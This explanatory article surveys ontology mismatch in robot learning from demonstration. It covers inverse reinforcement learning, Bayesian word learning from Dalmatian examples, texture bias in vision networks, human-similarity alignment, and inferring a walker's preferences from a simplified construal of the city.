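# Ontology mismatch between humans and AI systems in learning from demonstration

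## How machines learn from demonstrations, and where concepts enter

Learning from demonstration is a way of programming a machine by example. A person performs a task, or guides the machine through it by hand, and an algorithm turns the recordings into a rule for acting in new situations. Engineers use it for tasks, such as driving, that people can do much more easily than they can describe. A driver balances following distance, speed, choice of lane, and distance from pedestrians and the kerb. Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify how much weight to give each.

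Any method of learning from demonstrations has to describe each example using some set of objects, properties and distinctions, which is the machine's ontology. The person giving the demonstration has an ontology too. An ontology mismatch is a difference between the two that changes what the machine learns from a demonstration. With such a mismatch, the machine can copy or explain every example and still learn the wrong thing.

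### One cup, several lessons

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. Because controlling everything at once is hard, the person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything. The cup passes a nearby laptop at varying distances, even though the person cares about the laptop too. Later the robot holds the cup level but carries it uncomfortably close to the keyboard.

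Now suppose the person takes more care and swings the cup in a wide arc around the laptop. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) lists some lessons a robot could draw from a similar demonstration with a second person at the table: stay close to that person, avoid the laptop, do both, or move in curves. The paper's simulated version of the task has five features, or measurable aspects of the situation. Four are distances (to the table, the laptop, the second person and that person's face), and the fifth is the mug's orientation. Someone might want more of each feature, want less of it or not care about it, which makes 242 possible preferences, excluding indifference to all five. But the robot records 19 numbers, the positions and rotations of everything involved, and the lesson could in principle concern any of them, including the laptop's angle, which none of the five features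 measures.

### Copying actions and inferring goals

In imitation learning, the more direct of the two main approaches, the machine learns a mapping from situations to the demonstrator's actions. The recordings pair what the sensors registered at each moment with what the person did next. A model trains on these pairs until it can predict the action from the sensor readings, and the robot then carries out the predicted action. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of large robot models, gives the example of RT-1, which maps observations and a goal stated in words directly to actions. Nobody has to specify what makes one outcome better than another. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) notes that the machine also copies the demonstrator's mistakes and performs poorly when conditions change. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of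 the table, for example, the arm may still swing out around its old position.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes after the reason for the behaviour. It infers a reward function, which scores situations by how much the person wants them, and the robot then plans its own actions to score well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first set out the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In a common version, the designer starts by choosing the features. The list phi(s) gives their values in a situation s: the tilt of the cup, say, and its distance from the laptop. The reward is a weighted sum,

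R(s) = theta · phi(s),

where theta holds one weight per feature. A large positive weight on the distance from the laptop means that the person wants the cup far away from it. A trajectory, which is the whole path from start to finish, earns the sum of the rewards along the way. The features stay fixed throughout, and the learning concerns theta alone.

The learner also needs an assumption about how people act on their rewards. Nobody moves perfectly, so the noisily rational model allows any trajectory and makes the better ones exponentially more likely:

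P(trajectory) ∝ exp(beta · R(trajectory)).

The constant beta sets how reliably the person chooses well. Choice is random when beta is zero and approaches the optimum as beta goes to infinity (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). Converting the proportion into a probability requires dividing by the total over every trajectory the person could have chosen. Accordingly, Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat a demonstration as a choice from all possible trajectories in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). They warn that the learner may assume the wrong set of options because it never observes the actual set.

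With that model, the learner can infer theta from a demonstration. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a given theta after the demonstration is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that a person with that theta would have produced the demonstration. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the single best-fitting theta. Their algorithm totals each feature along the demonstrated trajectories, compares that with the total the current weights predict, and adjusts each weight according to the difference, repeating until the totals match. For example, if the person kept the cup further from the laptop than the weights predicted, the weight on that distance goes up.

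Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The 22 features in their model counted miles on each type of road and turns of each type. Suppose one driver avoided a certain street because a school lets out there at three. The model could represent his choice only as a preference about road types, speed limits, lanes and turns.

The noisily rational model is a simplification. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every practical model of how preferences lead to behaviour will be wrong to some degree, since a complete one would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The noisily rational model leaves out teaching, among other things. IRL usually assumes the demonstrator does the task efficiently, as if no robot were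 watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would stop to show where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot that has stood too long on the hotplate.

### Two representations of the same demonstration

Bobu and colleagues replace the single list of features used so far with two, one for the person and one for the robot. The person and the robot observe the same events through different senses, and each has a representation, a function that turns raw observations into features (phi_H for the human and phi_R for the robot). The human representation is selective. For example, someone who wants to know whether two unfamiliar objects have the same shape will look around both and build a rough three-dimensional model, and will probably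 ignore their colour.

The person acts on phi_H, but the machine interprets the action through phi_R. In imitation learning, it associates the action with the situation as phi_R describes it. In IRL, it searches for a reward, defined on phi_R, that would explain the action. Both methods therefore assume that phi_R already captures what is in phi_H, or that the machine can easily recover it. Bobu and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect this to happen naturally. Designers cannot list in advance everything that a user might care about. Raw observations leave out much less, but a machine that learns directly from them needs a very large and varied set of demonstrations. Without one, it tends to learn accidental correlations.

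An example with invented numbers shows how bad the result can be. There are only two paths across the table. The straight path is 1.0 metre long and passes 0.1 metres from the laptop, and the detour is 1.2 metres long and passes 0.4 metres from it. The person's reward is twice the distance from the laptop, minus the length of the path, so the straight path scores −0.8 and the detour −0.4. With beta set to 5, the noisily rational model predicts that the person takes the detour about 88% of the time.

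A robot whose phi_R contains only path length has one weight to fit to these demonstrations, and a value of +2 per metre reproduces the 88% exactly. The inferred reward function therefore rewards long paths for their own sake. On an empty table, the person would go straight across, but the robot would usually take a longer path. A thousand more demonstrations would only make the estimate of +2 more precise. If the designer had ruled out positive weights on length as absurd, the best remaining fit would be zero, which would make the person's choices look random.

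Abbeel and Ng proved a guarantee that shows why the feature list matters more than the weights. They call the features "known" and assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of them. Under that assumption, a robot whose average feature totals come close to the expert's performs nearly as well by the expert's own standard, even if it has inferred the wrong weights. If the true reward contains an extra term that the features cannot express, the robot may fall further short of the expert, by an amount that can grow in proportion to that term's largest value. The added shortfall is small if the missing term is trivial, but the robot cannot determine from the demonstrations whether it is.

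### Other ways for the lesson to go wrong

Ontology mismatch is easy to confuse with ordinary noise. More demonstrations will average out random slips, such as those caused by shaky hands or wandering attention, but they will not supply a missing feature. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, note that when a representation cannot explain what somebody did, the robot may not be able to tell whether the representation is at fault or the person was careless. They also describe a worse case, "feature confusion", in which the representation lacks what the person meant but is flexible enough to explain the behaviour anyway. The robot that came to favour long paths is an example.

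The demonstrator may also be inattentive, as in the first version of the cup story. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own beta, which multiplies that feature's weight. If the demonstrations show no consistent distance from the laptop, the weight may be close to zero because the person doesn't care about the laptop, or the beta may be close to zero because the person cares but was busy with the cup. The robot already has the right feature but lacks evidence about its weight, which it can get by asking.

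A false belief is different from a mismatch in concepts. Someone who thinks a full cup is empty may carry it at a tilt. The person and the robot both have the concept of a full cup and disagree only about whether this cup is full. If the robot assumes the person knows the cup is full, it will infer that spilling doesn't matter. The robot needs a better model of the person's beliefs but doesn't need new concepts, though some methods try to infer goals and concepts together.

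Robots also have different bodies from people. *DexRoam* (2026), a system that trains a mobile two-handed robot on recordings of humans, handles this difference, called embodiment mismatch in the paper, by converting the person's movements into movements that the robot's body can make. The robot can still learn what the person demonstrated. Different sensors can cause an ontology mismatch, but they don't always. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that a camera image can reveal an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, so a robot with only a camera may be unable to represent something that the person acts on. However, a person who judges a distance by eye and a robot that measures it with a laser are using the same concept.

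Even a learner that shared the person's concepts could not expect to find a unique reward function, because many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and Amin and Singh (2016) separate the reasons for it in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, since a person who values all situations equally has no reason to prefer one behaviour to another. Changing the units of a reward, or adding the same amount everywhere, also leaves every decision the same, so scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. These two ambiguities do little practical harm. A more troublesome one arises when the environment never brings two candidate rewards into conflict. For example, if the laptop always stands next to a vase, avoiding the laptop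 looks the same as avoiding the vase.

Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove this last kind of ambiguity. For example, the learner could separate the laptop from the vase and watch the person again. But the proof assumes a fixed set of situations that the person and the learner describe in the same way, and this assumption fails when their ontologies don't match.

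### Four forms of ontology mismatch

Roboticists often classify mismatches by the repair the robot needs. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (Lee, Dennler and colleagues, 2026) uses three edits: adding a missing feature, generalizing one that is too specific, and masking one that is irrelevant. This works well when only the robot's list of features is in question. Comparing the robot's ontology with the human's gives a slightly different classification, with four forms of mismatch.

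A person may ignore a distinction that the machine makes. Suppose someone emptying a dishwasher puts the mugs on the shelf in whatever order they pick them up, and the blue ones happen to end up on the left. The person treats all the mugs alike for this task, but a machine that represents colour could learn to put blue mugs on the left, because nothing in the demonstration shows that their placement was accidental.

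In other cases the machine lacks a feature. Someone sorting laundry puts the wool in a separate pile because it shrinks. If the machine registers colour and size but not fabric, it cannot represent this rule and will fit the closest substitute that its features allow. If most of the wool that day was grey, for example, it will put grey items in that pile.

The machine may also rely on a different feature that coincides with the right one throughout the demonstrations. Suppose a person waters the plants whose soil is dry, but all the dry pots stand in the sunny window, so the machine learns to water whatever is in the window. More demonstrations with the same arrangement will not expose the error, but moving the pots will. This kind of error overlaps with the ambiguity in the laptop and vase example. If the machine represents both dryness and position, the two readings are competing rewards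 in terms the person and machine share, and rearranging the pots once can decide between them. If it represents only position, rearranging the pots reveals that something is wrong but does not supply the concept of dryness needed to correct it.

Finally, the machine can have a concept that the person lacks. A baker decides when to take bread out of the oven by its smell and the colour of the crust. A machine with records of many thousands of loaves might track a pattern in the steam and the rate of rise that predicts a soggy middle, but that bakers have no word for. The person could have named the colour of the mugs but didn't care about it, whereas the baker cannot ask the machine to use this pattern or tell from its behaviour whether it already does.

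## Teaching a category with three pictures of Dalmatians

Teaching a word by pointing is a simple kind of demonstration. An adult points at a Dalmatian and says "dog", and the child must work out what else the word covers. Psychologists have measured how people generalise from examples like this, and their results give a standard for judging what a machine with different concepts would learn from the same pictures.

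### Gavagai and grue

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described the difficulty in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part", or a brief stage in the life of a rabbit. Anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at its parts and at its current stage, so more pointing will not show which meaning is correct.

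Nelson Goodman raised a related problem about prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green if someone examines it before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Until that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which imply different colors for emeralds first examined later. Which concept looks simpler depends on the ontology a learner starts with. The date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to dismiss it, because someone who had grown up with "grue", and with "bleen" for the reverse, would need a date to define "green".

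An ordinary child learning a word faces both problems. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) lists some of the things "dog" could mean to a child who hears it used for a Dalmatian named Max: all dogs, all mammals, all spotted things, all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse, or things that are dogs if first observed before next Monday but cats if first observed later. Yet two-year-olds learn such words from a few examples, without needing to be told what isn't a dog.

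### One Dalmatian and three Dalmatians

To find out how people do this, Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 adults to help a puppet, Mr Frog, who spoke a different language. On some trials the adults saw one picture with a made-up name, such as a Dalmatian called a "fep". On others they saw three feps, which might be three Dalmatians, three dogs of different breeds, or three different animals. They then picked out the other feps from 24 pictures, which included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used a green pepper or a yellow truck in place of the Dalmatian, and the percentages below are averages across the animal, vegetable and vehicle trials.

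After seeing one Dalmatian, the adults chose 96% of the other Dalmatians, 76% of the other dogs and 9% of the other animals. After three Dalmatians, they chose 95% of the other Dalmatians but only 16% of the other dogs. After three dogs of different breeds, they chose 91% of the other dogs, and after three different animals, they chose 87% of the remaining animals. With three examples, they settled each time on the narrowest familiar category that included them all.

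Three- and four-year-olds did something similar with toys, though less consistently. In one version of the experiment, with terriers in place of Dalmatians, the experimenter named one toy three times for some children and three similar toys once each for others. Children who had seen one toy extended the word to other members of the middle-sized category (dogs, in the case of the terrier) 40% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had seen three. Since both groups heard the word three times, the difference evidently came from the number of objects.

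The drop from 76% to 16% is hard to explain as a process of elimination, because three Dalmatians are consistent with exactly the same categories as one. But if "fep" meant "dog", it would be a bigger coincidence for three feps in a row to be Dalmatians than for one.

Xu and Tenenbaum turn this into a formula by assuming that the teacher picks examples at random from the category. If the category has K members, the chance of picking any particular one is 1/K. For n independent picks, the chances multiply:

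likelihood = (1 / size of category)^n,

provided that the category contains every example. If it doesn't, the likelihood is zero. They call this the size principle. As with the robot's weights, Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior probability for each category.

Suppose a small world contains 10 Dalmatians, 100 dogs (including the Dalmatians) and 1,000 animals (including the dogs), and the learner initially considers the three categories equally likely. After the learner sees one Dalmatian, the likelihoods are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, which add up to 0.111, so the probability of "Dalmatians" is 0.1/0.111, or about 90%.

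| Category | Size | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 10 | 90.1% | 99.9% |
| Dogs | 100 | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Animals | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.0001% |

The adults were much more willing than this learner to extend a word from one Dalmatian to all dogs. They seem to start with a preference for mid-sized categories, such as "dog" or "truck", which a different prior can represent. If their answers after one and three examples are read as probabilities, they fit a prior of about 11 to 1 in favour of dogs over Dalmatians, with the dog category about four times as large as the Dalmatian one. The children's preference was weaker, and Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults may have acquired theirs from long experience of how people use words.

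The prior also determines whether a learner can generalise at all. A learner that gave equal weight to every possible set of objects, including Quine's and Goodman's oddities, would never apply the word to anything new. The smallest set containing the three Dalmatians is the set of just those three, so the size principle would favour it over every other set. To generalise, a learner has to rule out nearly all the logically possible categories in advance, or give them almost no weight. The remaining categories are its hypothesis space.

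### Becoming surer of the wrong concept

A learner with a different hypothesis space might have the concepts "dogs" and "animals" but no concept of a breed. In place of "Dalmatians" it has "black-and-white spotted things", a category with eight members: six of the ten Dalmatians, a spotted pony and a spotted umbrella. The teacher, who means "Dalmatian", shows it a black-spotted Dalmatian. The likelihoods are now 1/8 for spotted things, 1/100 for dogs and 1/1,000 for animals, and the learner is 92% sure that "fep" means a black-and-white spotted thing. After three such Dalmatians it is 99.95% sure. More examples of the same kind increase its confidence further, and it will still call the spotted umbrella a "fep".

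The calculation is correct, but the 99.95% only measures how probable the best category in the learner's hypothesis space is relative to the others in it, not whether the space includes the teacher's category. Adding "Dalmatians" to the space would not be enough to correct the error from these examples. The spotted category has eight members and the Dalmatian category would have ten, so each black-spotted Dalmatian favours the spotted category by another factor of 1.25, and only a prior in favour of breeds could offset this.

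A teacher who really chose at random would soon expose the problem, because the other four Dalmatians have brown spots. If one of the three examples has brown spots, the likelihood of "black-and-white spotted things" falls to zero. But the learner without a concept of breeds then becomes 99.9% sure, wrongly, that "fep" means "dog".

Xu and Tenenbaum avoided this problem in their model. After the word-learning task, the adults rated the similarity of pairs of the pictured objects from 1 to 9, and a clustering algorithm turned the ratings into a tree of nested categories. The model's hypothesis space therefore came from the people whose behaviour it was meant to predict. A machine that learns from photographs has to form its own groupings, and they may differ from the teacher's.

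### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reported a difference of this kind between people and convolutional neural networks, which build up a description of an image from small patches. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers used software to repaint one object with the texture of another, producing for example a cat with an elephant's skin, and asked people and networks to name what they saw. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network.

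The training photographs help to explain the result. Cats in photographs nearly always have both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a network can learn either. Fur alone is almost enough. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures went by shape 81% of the time.

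Later models vary. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports 87% for a very large network with a different design, the highest figure recorded by then. Yet in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), which tested models that combine vision with language, OpenAI's GPT-4V had one of the lowest scores. Results were still mixed in autumn 2026. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a model that comes close to the human pattern. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard vision models trained on a small set of images still rely mainly on texture, and that adding language to the training shifts them towards shape.

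There are also good reasons to doubt the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainting covers the background as well as the object, which gives a network much more texture than shape. The people answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the score is a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They therefore also measure a model's sensitivity to shape and to texture separately.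 The result also depends on the pictures used. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original pictures, but on a cleaner set, with a similar ratio, it scored 0.49, which is almost neutral.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from pictures at a time, rather than making shape and texture conflict. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts, it kept only 28%, whereas people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62%. The networks of 2018 therefore depended far more than people do on local shape, a difference that "texture instead of shape" described poorly. Better training has since closed much of the gap.

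### Training on what people find similar

A network's groupings could differ from a person's in many ways besides shape and texture. A more general approach is to ask people which things are alike and check whether the network's groupings match. One convenient question is whether the first of three objects is more like the second or the third.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, work out what disagreement on such questions should cost. A teacher describes a new object to a student only by answering questions of this kind. Suppose the two of them disagree on a proportion ε of comparisons. Each answer then carries

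1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information. With no disagreement, that is one full bit. At 10% disagreement it is 0.53 bits, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers, and at 50% the answers are worthless. Beyond 50% the value rises again, because a student who knows that most answers will come out reversed can simply reverse them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, with learning from few examples at its worst when agreement is middling.

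Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people and found the predicted U-shape. The models most similar to people learned new categories best from a few labelled examples, and the least similar models did better than those in the middle. The pattern also held for paintings, toys and statues of familiar objects. By one measure of similarity to people, the five most similar models got 62% right, the middle five 39% and the five least similar 51%. Similarity to people explained about 20% of the variation in learning from one example per category, though the link was weaker for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the objects in the similarity judgements. They conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for learning well from little data, but not necessary.

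A correlation across existing models cannot show that the similarity causes the better learning, since good training might produce both. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) changed the similarity directly. They adjusted a large vision model to match people's choices of the odd one out of three objects. This "teacher" model's choices matched people's 61.7% of the time, close to the 66.7% ceiling set by disagreements among the people. The researchers then used it to generate a huge number of artificial judgements about ImageNet pictures, and retrained other models on those judgements.

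The largest gains came on broad distinctions. On triplets drawn from very different categories, the original models chose the same odd one out as most people 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After retraining, they did so 66% to 69% of the time. An individual person matched the majority of the others only 62% of the time, so the retrained models predicted the typical answer better than most people do. Retraining also moved lizards towards other animals in one model, which had originally placed them near plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background. This makes the model much better suited to learning the category "animal" from a picture of a lizard.

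Muttenthaler and colleagues then gave the models one labelled picture per category and asked them to classify the rest. Retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, in one case by a factor of 2.7. Retraining also helped when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the same models improved after a known change. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on the same triplets, did about as well as the better models had before retraining and clearly worse than the retrained ones. Training on language as well as images was therefore not enough to produce the human groupings.

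The kind of similarity seems to matter too. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that those that agreed more with people's judgements across broad categories were also easier for people to interpret. It found no such link for fine distinctions, such as which butterflies look alike, but six models are too few to rule one out.

### Whether similarity is enough

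The Dalmatian results show that a machine with human-like similarity judgements need not generalise as people do. Suppose a learner's similarity judgements match a person's perfectly, and it extends a word to anything close enough to the nearest example. A Labrador is about as close to one Dalmatian as to the nearest of three nearly identical Dalmatians, so this learner would call it a fep about as often in both cases. People's rate fell from 76% with one Dalmatian to 16% with three. To reproduce that drop, the learner also needs a suitable prior and an assumption about how the teacher chose the examples.

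A single similarity score also works poorly for categories that cut across each other. Xu and Tenenbaum give the example of a furniture shop, where a wooden chair belongs with metal chairs under one word and with wooden tables under another. People switch between the two groupings depending on the word, but a fixed score cannot represent both. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for context, and that similarity may vary between people and cultures.

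The measured gains are also in accuracy, meaning how often a model puts a picture in the category that the dataset's makers chose. A model can become more accurate without becoming more like a person in its remaining errors or in how uncertain it is after one example. A direct test would give a retrained model Mr Frog's task and check whether its rate of choosing other dogs drops as steeply as people's does when it sees three Dalmatians instead of one. Until a model passes such a test, the evidence supports only the claim that human-like similarity judgements usually help a machine learn human categories from few examples.

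### Concepts before values

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) draw on problems like these to argue that machines and people must share the concepts in which people express their values before machines can be given those values, which is the aim of most work on AI safety. Their simplest example is a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult may both want a fair division but disagree about which division is fair, because the child lacks the concept of volume. They also cite an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Giving such a system the goal of protecting wolves would do little to protect them, even if it fully adopted the goal.

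Rane and colleagues also use Quine's argument. They say that because the same words are compatible with many meanings, fluent conversation does not prove that a machine means what people mean, and mutual understanding has to rest on a shared conceptual structure. They propose building that structure by connecting language to sight, touch and other senses, and by letting machines and people correct misunderstandings as they talk.

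But Quine's argument also applies to two people. Nobody has verified that a neighbour means rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts, yet neighbours still agree about rabbits. If no amount of behaviour can establish shared concepts, no test of a machine can establish them either, and the requirement looks impossible to meet. Rane and colleagues reply in part that people can presume more about each other because they have similar bodies and experiences, so machines should face a higher standard of proof. Looking inside the machine may supply some of that proof, but they concede that human-like representations do not guarantee human-like use of concepts. Their stated goal is itself behavioural, since they want communication with machines to work as well as communication between people.

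Sucholutsky and Griffiths also note that human ways of representing a problem are of little use in fields such as protein folding, where a machine does better to follow the physics. The U-shaped relationship they found suggests that a model doesn't always need human-like representations to learn what people teach, since some of the least human-like models learned human categories fairly well.

The objection is persuasive against a demand for identical concepts, but it doesn't apply to the juice and wolf examples, where the difference changes a decision. People can discover such a difference by finding a case that fits one concept but not the other. A learner that takes "fep" to mean a black-and-white spotted thing will do no harm in a kennel full of black-spotted Dalmatians, but before sending it anywhere else, its teacher needs to know that it would also call the umbrella a fep.

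## Inferring the wishes of a walker who does not know a building is unlocked

What an observer should infer about a person's wishes from their actions depends on how that person sees the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is walking through a city to get coffee. She would much rather go to a small bakery than to a fast-food shop, where she would have to queue and overpay. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. Some are unlocked, so she could cut through, but she doesn't know this and treats them all as walls, so she goes to the fast-food shop.

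An observer using ordinary IRL knows which buildings are unlocked and assumes that Alice does too. Alice didn't take a route to the bakery that the observer's map shows as clear, so the observer concludes that she prefers fast food. A robot that used this conclusion to fetch her coffee would go to the wrong shop.

### Planning with a simplified world

Rane and colleagues describe Alice's view of the city as a construal, which is the simplified version of a task that a person plans with. The idea comes from Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. Attention is limited, so people leave out details that would not improve their plans. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, illustrate this with a driver who wants to overtake a car on a motorway. There is a second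 car in the passing lane and a third parked at the roadside. In their version of the theory, each construal has a value:

value of construal = value of the resulting plan − number of objects in the construal.

The first term measures how well the plan would work in the real world. Leaving out the car in the passing lane would make planning slightly easier but could cause a crash, whereas the plan would work just as well without the parked car. The best construal therefore contains the two moving cars.

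Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes. Its preregistered predictions helped to explain which obstacles people were aware of and could later recall.

Not every omission is sensible under the theory. If Alice weighed benefits and drawbacks perfectly, she would include the unlocked building, because it leads to much better coffee. Banerjee and colleagues allow for such cases by adding habits of attention to the formula. For example, a driver from southern California may have learned to ignore ice, while one from North Dakota may have learned to look out for it.

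### Two unknowns instead of one

Ordinary IRL uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function R from a path:

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) · P(R).

To calculate P(path | R), the observer has to know where each action leads, and ordinary IRL assumes that the person plans with the true answer. Rane and colleagues treat the person's construal as a second unknown:

P(R, construal | path) ∝ P(path | R, construal) · P(R, construal).

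Alice is still noisily rational, but she plans in the world as she construes it. To find out what she wants, the observer adds up the probability of each possible wish across all the ways she might construe the world.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. The observer watches Alice in three neighbourhoods. In the first, the bakery is on an open street, and she goes there. In the other two, it is in a courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food shop. Assume that someone who thinks both shops are reachable picks the preferred one 90% of the time, and someone who thinks only one is reachable goes to that one. Assume also that all four combinations of preference and construal are equally likely beforehand.

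| Alice prefers | She treats unlocked buildings as | Probability of her three choices | Probability of this combination afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Passages | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.8% |
| Bakery | Walls | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 82.6% |
| Fast food | Passages | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 7.4% |
| Fast food | Walls | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 | 9.2% |

The joint model assigns an 83% probability to Alice preferring the bakery. Ordinary IRL uses only the two rows with passages, and assigns a 90% probability to her preferring fast food.

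The joint model depends on the walk in the first neighbourhood. If every bakery had been in a courtyard, the model would never have put the probability that the walker prefers the bakery above 50%, however many walks it was given, because people who treat the buildings as walls go to the fast-food shop whichever of the two they prefer.

### Twelve paths and a hundred judges

Rane and colleagues simulated the problem in three grid mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Dark blue three-by-three blocks stand for the buildings. Some blocks contain light blue squares, called notches, that a walker can pass through. Walkers either used the notches or treated each block as solid, and preferred either the pink goal or the yellow one. Each of the four resulting scenarios was run in all three mazes, which gave twelve paths.

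Both models inferred the right preference in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, Alice's, the walker preferred pink but ignored the notches, and so reached pink in only one of three mazes. The joint model still inferred a preference for pink, while the reward-only model was confident that the walker preferred yellow.

The researchers showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker preferred pink and whether the walker realised that notches were passable. When walkers used notches, people correctly identified a preference for pink 99% of the time and a preference for yellow 98% of the time. When walkers ignored notches, the figures were 70% for pink and 98% for yellow. In Alice's scenario, people therefore made the same mistake as ordinary IRL 30% of the time.

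Rane and colleagues also report that people's judgements of preference correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and at 0.757 with the reward-only model's. Each correlation rests on only four points, one per scenario, so the usual approximate 95% interval runs from 0.13 to almost 1 for the joint model and from −0.75 to 0.99 for the reward-only model. The two correlations therefore do little to show which model is better.

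Among walkers who ignored the notches, 70% of people said that the first walker preferred pink, but only 2% said this of the second. The reward-only model infers a preference for yellow in both cases. The conference version of *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) added a statistical test, which showed that the difference in people's answers was far too large to be due to chance.

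However, the judges had read in their instructions that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and that a goal might then seem inaccessible. The experiment therefore shows that most people can use this explanation when someone offers it, but not how often they would think of it themselves. The researchers also gave the joint model the two possible construals. They acknowledge that such a simple list would be inadequate in the real world, where people could be overlooking countless things.

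In Alice's scenario, a designer using ordinary IRL would see no sign of a problem, because a preference for yellow explains her paths well. In other cases the fit is visibly poor. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tends to ignore ice, in a grid where ice makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. They gave an IRL algorithm the driver's true rewards, then let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust how noisy and far-sighted the modeled driver was. The simulated driver had crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the best-fitting IRL driver mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A poor fit like this could alert a designer that the person is planning with a different picture of the world, though it would not reveal which one.

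Banerjee and colleagues also ran the inference in the other direction, using known rewards to estimate what drivers tend to overlook. In scenes from real traffic recordings, 12 minutes of simulated driving was enough to recover a driver's habits of attention. All the drivers were simulated, and the researchers left the problem of inferring rewards and attention together to later work.

### How much the mistake can cost

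To show how serious the problem could be, Rane and colleagues use a theorem from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. It limits how much worse a learner can do when the demonstrator's world works differently from its own:

loss ≤ γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)².

Here R_max is the size of the largest reward, positive or negative, available at any step. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, so with γ = 0.9 a reward one step later is worth 90% as much. The mismatch d compares the two worlds' probabilities for what happens next. It adds up the absolute differences for each action in each situation and takes the largest total.

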